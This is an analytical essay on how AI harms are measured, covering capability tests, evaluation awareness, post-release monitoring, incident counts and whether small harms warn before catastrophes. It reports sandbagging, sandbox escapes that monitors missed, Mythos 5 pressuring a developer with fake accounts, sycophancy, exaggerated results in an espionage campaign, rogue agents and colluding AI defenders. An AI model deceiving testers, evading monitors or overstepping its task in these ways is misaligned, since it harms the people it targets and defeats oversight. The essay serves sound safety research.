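Some of these conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access and no employees to trick, and a real attacker would have both. A person could also have steered the models, or given them better tools and a bigger budget. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a description of the models' ability, but the results could still overstate the harm, because a live company would have people trying to stop the attack.

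A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of catching the intruder in each hour. A 15.4-hour attack would then go undetected about 20% of the time, but a 42.6-hour attack only about 1% of the time. Both models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, yet the faster one would be almost 18 times as likely to go undetected. The models might also have worked more quietly and slowly if they had been penalized for getting caught. AISI had earlier acknowledged that its simulations included no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

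Capability tests also leave out the effect of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Astra, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would get through at least once about 83% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. A December 2025 UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also describes safeguards that are improving but can still fail. The time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's rules had risen from minutes to several hours between generations, but they could bypass the protections of every system they tested.

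Zero Energy is good evidence that the Astra models can do the technical part of a serious attack, but weak evidence about how often such attacks would succeed. Real attacks by people using AI increased that autumn, but the increase alone isn't enough to determine which abilities caused it.

### Models that recognise a test

Predicting harm from capability tests assumes that the model was trying. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. Researchers trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team tried to identify them. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* reports that neither training the models not to refuse nor training them on other tasks where they weren't holding back brought out the hidden abilities. The models in the game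 showed their full abilities only when given a password, and a model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier or harder to detect.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it can do. A model that recognizes it is being tested has an obvious reason to behave well, but no particular reason to get mathematics questions wrong unless it is deliberately underperforming.

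Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports how often the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour, and a judge found that this had happened in 43% of the transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a figure of 96% for a pre-release version, but this counts the cases in which the model considered that it might be in such a test, whether or not it acted on the thought.

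cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is the number that people need. If recognising the test mostly changed the tone of an answer, the results are still useful. If the model would otherwise have done something harmful in one tenth of those 43% of cases, the tests missed harmful behaviour in more than 4% of transcripts, which would be alarming.

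Awareness of being tested may not always make a model look better. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside a test that AISI was running. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

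Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models did better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

Testers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to settle such questions, but this is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to figures from the report given by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40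 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this could presumably also work out that it was being tested without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

Another result in the same report could lead readers to confuse ability with behaviour. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are meant to restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The lower figure is closer to how the model behaved when told to escape, although the 45% is a better guide to what a thief could do with it.

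### From scores to money

The most direct way to connect test scores to harm is to model the whole attack. Murray and colleagues did this for cybercrime, where test scores affect their calculation only through expert opinion. They got these opinions from human experts for one type of attack and from language models acting as experts for others.

Almost everything in the final figure therefore rests on judgement, and the laboratory trial offers a rare check on such judgement. Specialists and people with strong records as forecasters predicted that 12% of the beginners taking part would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. In fact, 6.6% did so without AI and 5.2% with it. One trial in biology can't show that security experts make the same mistake, but errors of this size compound when people multiply estimates together. If each of four factors is 50% too high, the result is about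 five times the correct figure.

When models improve quickly, they may soon solve every task on a benchmark. Their scores can't rise any further, so a calculation based on those scores can't reflect later improvements. Someone then has to choose a harder benchmark and ask the experts again.

A calculation like this still helps identify which assumptions matter most. But a government that used the final figure to decide whether to allow a release would be relying mostly on the opinions of a small panel.

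### What a release gate needs from a test

Supporters of gates can accept nearly all of this, because a gate can work by ruling out danger, which doesn't require a forecast of harm. If skilled testers remove a model's safeguards, give it good tools and still can't get useful help with any step of an attack, then the chance in the toy example stays at 0.001, and it doesn't matter that nobody knows the true values of the other steps. The many steps between ability and harm then give extra reason for confidence.

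A model's failure on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough. Thesis9 points out that GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time or different prompts. A model can also fail by chance. One that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a success rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence, and a much lower rate would be enough for a criminal with hundreds of possible targets. Clean results also go out of date. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

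The bigger problem is that the best models now show the dangerous capabilities the tests look for. AISI's results support OpenAI's own judgement that both Astra models reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its framework. When a test can't rule out danger, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and that depends on how much harm would follow if they failed. Supporters of testing before release hoped to avoid that question about harm, but it has to be answered here, as it did with Opus 4.

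Tests can also rank models, which is easier than measuring harm. The security firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports higher success rates for Astra than for Sol, at 63% versus 14% on the easy challenges, 30% versus 15% on the medium ones and 39% versus 17% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. Zero Energy ranked the two models in the same order. When tests built by different people produce the same ranking, they are probably measuring something real, and a developer can reasonably give the stronger model stronger safeguards without knowing how many attacks they will prevent.

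The absolute scores are harder to trust. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels evidently don't match what these models find difficult. Ranking models by ability also doesn't show which will do the most harm. An open-weight model that scores far below Astra could do more damage because no company can refuse its users' requests or close their accounts.

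## What monitoring after release can and cannot see

Finding out how many people use AI models to attack hospitals, or how many follow bad medical advice from a chatbot, requires looking at what happens after release. Even a perfect ranking of models by ability would not show this. The four main methods are analysing logs of what people ask a model, investigating suspicious accounts, collecting incident reports, and studying people as they use AI.

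*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a survey by NIST, the US standards institute. It combines extracts from 87 papers with participants' remarks from three workshops that NIST's AI centre held in April and May 2025. Two reviewers sorted this material by theme. The survey shows what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common or serious each difficulty is. It includes no papers from after June 2025, nine months before publication.

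Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds. The examples in the table are for a hospital that has bought an AI assistant for its doctors.

| Kind | What the hospital might check | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the answers are still as accurate as they were at first | Correct answers to compare them with are often late, expensive or missing |
| Operational | Whether the assistant stays available and fast | Logs are scattered across many computers |
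| Human factors | Whether doctors understand the answers and when to doubt them | Researchers know little about how people change their habits around AI |
| Security | Whether anyone is attacking or misusing the assistant | A model may behave differently when it recognises monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether staff use it within the law and the seller's terms | Rules differ from place to place and keep changing |
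| Large-scale impacts | Whether patients as a whole are better off | There are no settled measures of benefit |

The papers discussed security more than the workshops did, and human factors less. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. That would be a serious gap, because many failures in ordinary use depend on whether a person notices a wrong answer.

Some obstacles affect all six kinds. There are few agreed standards, and one workshop participant said it's "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Models change quickly, monitoring costs money, and companies gain little by publishing their failures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they were using. It also cites a finding that 9% of AI health tools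 registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

### What usage logs show

A company that hosts a model can record every conversation, but there are far too many for staff to read, and reading them would invade people's privacy. Anthropic's Clio tool is one attempt to address both problems. A model summarises each conversation without the personal details, a program groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions of the larger groups. They may discover that many people use the model for something nobody had thought to test.

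Hiding small groups protects individuals, but it also makes rare, dangerous uses easier to miss. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers acknowledge this trade-off between privacy and detail and say that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intends. For example, a question about a lethal dose could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. Patterns among Claude's users also may not hold for another company's users.

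Developers can also search logs for a particular problem. In October 2025 OpenAI described changes to how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or emotional reliance on AI. Raicu reports that the company estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 of 800 million people. The Australian Psychological Society reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

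These figures are alarming, but they don't show how much harm ChatGPT caused. Some of these people would have been just as ill without it, and some may have got help from it. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots. The figures are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07%.

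Distress can also build slowly, so no single message looks worrying. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates from May meant to detect such gradual changes.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

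During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers in several ways and trains the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

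The results of OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead.

OpenAI then watched early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would let such problems block a launch.

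This is a good case for monitoring, since a few days of real use exposed a fault that the tests had missed. But the small trial before launch also measured real use, and its results were misleading because it mostly measured whether people liked the answers. The testers' doubts were a better warning. OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it could not have discovered by testing the model.

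### Hackers who posed as security staff

Developers also look for people who deliberately misuse their models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by what it says was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

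The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

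A single request revealed little, but the sustained activity triggered detection. At its peak the group was sending thousands of requests, at several operations a second, faster than any human hacker could manage. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. It also notified victims, worked with the authorities and improved its classifiers. It hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took.

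Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model often can't recognise an attack because the attacker's own program holds the context. That happened here, but Anthropic could see a pattern across many requests that wasn't visible in any single one. The investigation also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything. A test that records only whether the model broke in would miss the time people lose on false successes.

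Anthropic can investigate only the use of its own models and count only the campaigns it catches. In Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, the entry for the November 2025 report also lists a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, with code names for 37 groups. The November report had one, but it was about a single campaign. Better detection could also explain some of the increase, as with counts of blocked accounts.

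### Watching people use AI

Logs record only what happens within the product. They may show that a doctor asked about a dose, but usually not whether the doctor followed the answer or what happened to the patient. In a field study, researchers observe or interview people in their normal surroundings, and ideally compare the results with those of similar people who don't have the tool. Researchers can also ask staff about their use of AI through personal accounts, which Rao and colleagues describe as a real problem for employers trying to monitor it.

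Field studies are slow and fairly expensive. One workshop participant complained that even a study exempt from the full rules on human research can take months to get approval, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Automatic pop-up surveys are cheaper, but another participant expected most people to ignore them and only unhappy users to reply. A field study of 200 doctors can show how they commonly use a tool, but it is so small that it will almost certainly miss a problem that affects one doctor in 10,000.

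### Counting incidents

Outsiders can't read the logs, so many rely on incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 entries added between May and July by theme. The largest group has 27 entries and covers scams and impersonation. Another 19 entries concern errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records, and 11 concern chatbots and self-harm, delusions or violence.

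The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 entries in November 2026, more than eleven times as many. It scans the news automatically and includes hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but haven't yet. Its entries from that month include a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components. The two databases therefore cover quite different things. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's tracker isn't an independent check on either, because it uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026).

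The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database both depend on what journalists choose to cover, and the AI Incident Database also depends on its editors' choices. While working on the summer batch, Atherton, one of its editors, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. According to Atherton's earlier roundup, the database had added 108 entries in the three months to January, so Atherton's closer look at Kosovo accounts for more than a third of the increase between the two batches. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The dates on which entries were added are also misleading, since the summer batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021.

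### Why a rising count doesn't prove rising risk

The longer trend looks dramatic. Williams and Scurrell take yearly totals from Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They read the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make it safe. That may be true, but the totals can't establish it, because three things determine them:

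recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

The total rose by a factor of 2.43 between 2023 and 2025. The table shows what this would imply about the risk of each use under invented assumptions about the other two factors.

| Change in use | Change in the share recorded | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | None | Up 62% |
| 3 times | None | Down 19% |
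| 3 times | Up by half | Down 46% |
| 3 times | Down by half | Up 62% |

The same count could therefore mean that AI has become much safer or much more dangerous per use. Total harm could still have risen in every row, and a government that pays for hospitals and police may care more about that total. But judging whether newer models are safer requires the rate of harm per use.

The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This gives the incident count a denominator, but the wrong one. More articles about AI companies' share prices would lower the percentage without making anyone safer.

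Measuring the risk of self-driving cars requires knowing how far they drive as well as how often they crash. US regulators make companies report certain crashes, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. An earlier study could compare Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers because it had the number of miles the robotaxis had driven with passengers and no driver, which was 7.14 million. Waymo had that figure, but public crash databases did not. Even when the mileage is known, a fair comparison has to match the cities, roads and driving conditions.

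Miles are a natural unit of use for cars, but AI models have no obvious equivalent. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the rate differs sevenfold depending on the unit. If an agent works for 15 hours on one instruction, it's unclear whether to count that as one use or several thousand.

### Who can see the evidence

Developers have most of the numbers needed to turn counts into rates. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes what each group can usually see. A developer's own staff can examine the model, its training data and its inner workings. Approved outside auditors can see some of this, and regulators can sometimes see all of it. Independent researchers and ordinary users can only enter inputs and see the outputs, although they may notice failures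 that never occur in the developer's tests.

A company that publishes its own figures has an incentive to make them look good, but outsiders can't simply demand the logs to check them. As Rao and colleagues report, logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers to keep their logs private. Legal duties to report serious incidents cover only those above the legal threshold. Monthly usage totals, broken down by broad type of use, would reveal much less about individuals than the logs would, and would improve the incident statistics considerably.

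More data wouldn't settle every argument. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica and the developer used different definitions of fairness, so the same records supported opposite conclusions. People who monitor AI will have similar disputes unless they agree beforehand on what counts as a failure.

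Open-weight models may leave no logs for anyone to share. If the spies had used such a model, no AI company would have noticed the unusual stream of requests, and the victims' security staff would have had to detect the attack. Anthropic or OpenAI might also ban fewer accounts because criminals had switched to open-weight models, where misuse is harder to see.

Some harm leaves records that nobody connects with AI. Suppose a region has about 1,000 hospital admissions a year for mistakes with medicines. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 30 in either direction, so 20 extra admissions caused by bad advice from chatbots wouldn't stand out in the total. Each patient would look like an ordinary case unless a doctor asked about chatbots, so an incident database would probably contain none of them.

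### What drug safety suggests

Medicine has tested products before release and monitored them afterwards for decades, so researchers have been able to measure how much each stage misses. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They counted 71 (32%) that later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind) or an FDA safety announcement. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

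*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, a later study, found that a much higher share of drugs, 36 of 52 (69%), had some safety action after approval, but it also counted ordinary new warnings on the label. Withdrawals, boxed warnings and safety announcements affected at most 12 of the 52 (23%), though these drugs were approved more recently and have had less time to show problems.

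So drug approval misses a fair number of serious risks, even though it requires trials in people, which AI developers rarely run before a release. Approval may still be useful, because these studies include only the drugs that passed and can't show how many dangerous ones it kept off the market.

Reporting after approval misses far more. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed studies that searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. Even for specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

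Multiplying the reports by a fixed number can't correct for under-reporting. If 82% of cases go unreported, the true total is between five and six times the reported one, but if 98% do, it's 50 times. A campaign that persuaded doctors to report 12% of cases instead of 6% would double the count even if no more patients were harmed. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI incidents, and the share that people report could be higher or lower than for drugs.

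Drug regulators at least know roughly how many people take each drug. Serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that serious reports increased four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Growth in prescriptions therefore can't explain most of the rise, though riskier drugs, sicker patients or better reporting might. AI researchers can't similarly rule out growth in use as the main explanation for a rise in reported harms.

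Monitoring AI is harder than monitoring medicines in some ways and easier in others. A drug stays the same for decades, but if a safety problem took 4.2 years to appear in an AI model, developers would already have released several newer generations. Patients usually know which drug they took, but a hospital under attack may never learn which model the attacker used. However, the developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it and replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI noticed that an update had made its model sycophantic and restored the old version within five days of starting the rollout, far faster than a drug company could find a side effect and recall the drug.

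## Will smaller harms give warning before a catastrophe?

OpenAI could deal with a flattering chatbot by restoring the old version, because most people can tolerate a few days of bad advice. Restoring an old version wouldn't stop an engineered epidemic. Monitoring protects people from a catastrophe only if smaller harms of the same kind come first, somebody notices them, and there is still time to respond.

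### The continuity hypothesis

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that smaller harms will usually give warning before a catastrophe. Under their continuity hypothesis, AI's effects on the world grow gradually, so dangerous behaviour appears in weak forms while people can still build defences against it. In an April 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed why anyone should believe this.

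Narayanan thinks progress is gradual by default, because AI has to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive. He also thinks people can make it gradual by letting weak models spread widely, so that defenders get practice against them and build up defences. If a government restricts access to models instead and the restrictions fail, the first dangerous model anybody faces may be a very strong one. He worries that if policy doesn't assume gradual progress, someone could demand costly preparations for almost anything, even aliens landing tomorrow.

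Only the point about learning in real organisations is evidence that smaller harms will give warning before a catastrophe. People would have to build the immune system, and the worry about policy is only a reason to want the hypothesis to be true.

Kapoor and Narayanan count the rogue agents of 2026 as evidence that smaller harms will give warning, since the public found out about the agents before they did serious harm. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give a less comforting account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, became much more active online in June and started hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the company had implied.

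The two accounts are compatible. A warning came before any serious harm, but the public learned of it at least about two months after the first signs. The agents involved also hid badly, so the warning is weak evidence that people would catch agents that are better at hiding.

### Continuous growth can still be very fast

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group doesn't dispute that progress will be continuous in the literal sense, but points out that something continuous can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. In the joint essay for Asterisk, the *AI 2027* forecasters likewise predict continuous progress that accelerates rapidly once AI automates AI research. The disagreement is therefore about how fast progress will be. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*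 adds that progress might speed up just as very dangerous abilities emerge and existing alignment methods stop working, leaving people the least time to respond when they need it most.

Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that people will try AI systems on less critical work before trusting them with important decisions, and that a system without common sense will fail these earlier tests. The AI Futures Project offers a counterexample in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its developer briefly took it down, and millions of people kept using it after it returned. This shows that a company can skip the earlier tests. But the failure was crude, public and quickly noticed, which is roughly what the continuity hypothesis predicts.

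*Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) relays a CNN report that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the spring after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source said the mistake "almost started a war". If the report is right, the chatbot was influencing very serious decisions before anyone had established that it was reliable enough. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, because their original essay explicitly excluded military AI, but it shows how much that exclusion matters.

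Deception is a deeper problem for relying on earlier tests. The AI Futures Project compares advanced AI to espionage, where even an agency with excellent computer security has to worry that some employees are spies. A competent spy does well in junior jobs to get senior ones. An AI system that behaved like this would have a good record on small tasks, and the small failures that are supposed to give warning might never happen.

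The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that control without alignment will hold for much longer than that. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, so it is better to avoid making Mossad want to kill you.

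AI defenders might not help either. If the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, the AI Futures Project expects they could ignore their assigned roles and make a deal. It concedes that defence might be possible if only some systems are misaligned, and that control might work indefinitely if AI never becomes very capable. The Mossad comparison is persuasive only to someone who already expects AI to become that formidable, and the two sides mostly disagree about whether it will.

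### What would count against each side

Narayanan has said that one sign that would change his mind is attackers gaining more than defenders as AI improves. He wanted regular contests to measure this, like the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition between automated systems that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. In April 2025 he saw no evidence of such a shift in any domain. By September 2026 his view on this had changed at least partly. He and Kapoor thought it plausible that better agents would upset the balance in cybersecurity, and though they weren't certain, they thought the evidence justified urgent action.

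Another test Cotra proposed was whether outsiders, if they could see inside the AI companies, would find them rapidly giving AI broad authority to lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He would also be impressed if an AI learned a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in a lab.

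One of his answers makes the hypothesis harder to refute. He said that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't done enough of the right kinds of measurement. That could well be true, but someone could give the same explanation after any catastrophe that came without warning.

The AI Futures Project's testable predictions are mostly about dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Ege Erdil, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance at about 20%. If 2029 arrives without one, the odds shift towards Erdil's view by a factor of at least 1.6 (80% divided by less than 50%). If it happens, they shift towards Kokotajlo's by a factor of at least 2.5. Neither result would be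 decisive, and the group's published range for when AI starts to improve itself is two to ten years from 2025, so that forecast could still prove correct until about 2035.

These dates are a test of how fast AI improves, and only an indirect test of whether warnings will come. A better test would be whether developers keep catching deceptive behaviour at a small scale and whether their fixes still work on much stronger models.

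### How little a clean record rules out

The 3/*n* limit on what a clean record can rule out comes from a short calculation. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability *p* in every model-year, meaning one model in use for one year. The chance of getting through *n* model-years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest risk that the quiet record still allows is the one that makes this chance 5%:

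(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3

Thirty model-years without incident are therefore still consistent with a risk of about 10% a year for each model. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 such model-years, or 150 years with 20 comparable models in use at a time.

The same limit applies to tests. The widely used benchmark AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that gives one harmful answer per thousand requests would get a perfect score on a test this size 59% of the time. Kaur's conclusion is more favourable to benchmarks, because 299 harmless answers are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. Existing tests can show that common failures are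 absent, but they are far too small to do the same for rare ones.

Whether a result counts as a pass also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check of an AI evaluation method that found no false positives in 20 trials. The upper limit on the false-positive rate was 13.9%, which passed under the 20% tolerance the protocol had set in advance but would have failed under a 10% tolerance.

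All these figures assume that the trials are independent, and they usually aren't. People often write test prompts in families, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse its siblings. The standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

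Model-years also share causes, because models from one developer tend to have similar training data, safeguards and blind spots. In an invented example, 30 model-years are split evenly among three developers, with a correlation of 0.5 within each. The divisor is 5.5, so the 30 model-years are equivalent to five or six independent ones. A record with no events would then be compatible with a risk of about 40% a year (from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too rough for such small numbers).

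Testers can get round the limit by deliberately looking for the failure. If a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, then failing to break a new model improves the odds that it is acceptable by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If the dangerous model would misbehave once in 1,000 requests and the acceptable one once in 2,000, 520 clean answers improve the odds by a factor of only 1.3. To know that the campaign catches 90% of dangerous models, testers have to try it on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The true figure would also be lower if a model recognised the test.

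People who monitor real harm mostly have to wait for it to happen, because they can't, for example, start an epidemic to test a warning system.

Testing can also help estimate the chance of failures that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, from the 1950s, uses the number of species a naturalist has seen exactly once to predict how often they will meet a new one. If a developer runs 2,000 test sessions and ten kinds of failure each appear once, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 10/2,000, or 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that gives an upper limit on this chance. The statistical guarantee still holds if the developer checks the limit after every session and stops when it is low enough.

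This is close to a mathematical version of the continuity hypothesis, because it uses past surprises to predict future ones. But it predicts only how often new failures will occur, and each failure counts the same however severe it is, whether a deleted file or a disabled power station. It also requires that the test tasks resemble real use, or differ from it in a way the developer knows.

### What a slow response costs

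If attacks grow steadily, the delay before a response multiplies them by

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose attacks double every month, and a government takes three months to detect the problem and respond. If it designs its response for 100 attacks a month, it will face 800 a month by the time the response is ready.

| Attacks double every | After 1 month's delay | After 3 months | After 12 months |
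|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |

Attacks can't keep doubling every month for long, because attackers run out of targets or of people to carry them out. The table is therefore a guide to the early stages, when a response would do the most good. Growth is continuous in every row, so the continuity hypothesis can be true and still leave too little time to respond. Whether there is enough time depends on how the delay compares with the doubling time.

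Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow growth mainly because organisations take years to change how they work. Cotra objected that this describes the last users to adopt AI, while the danger comes from the first harmful users, whom neither regulation nor caution will slow much. AI companies are another exception. Cotra worries that they will use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so that most of its effects on everyone else arrive late and close together. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely but supports requiring enough transparency to find out.

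If attacks double monthly, cutting the delay from three months to one reduces their growth during that time from eightfold to twofold. If they double yearly, the same cut helps only slightly.

### Which harms come in small sizes first

How useful a warning is depends on whether people can undo the harm and whether small cases tend to come before large ones.

| Hazard | Can people undo the harm? | Do small cases come first? |
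|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Mostly, since banks can repay money | Yes, constantly |
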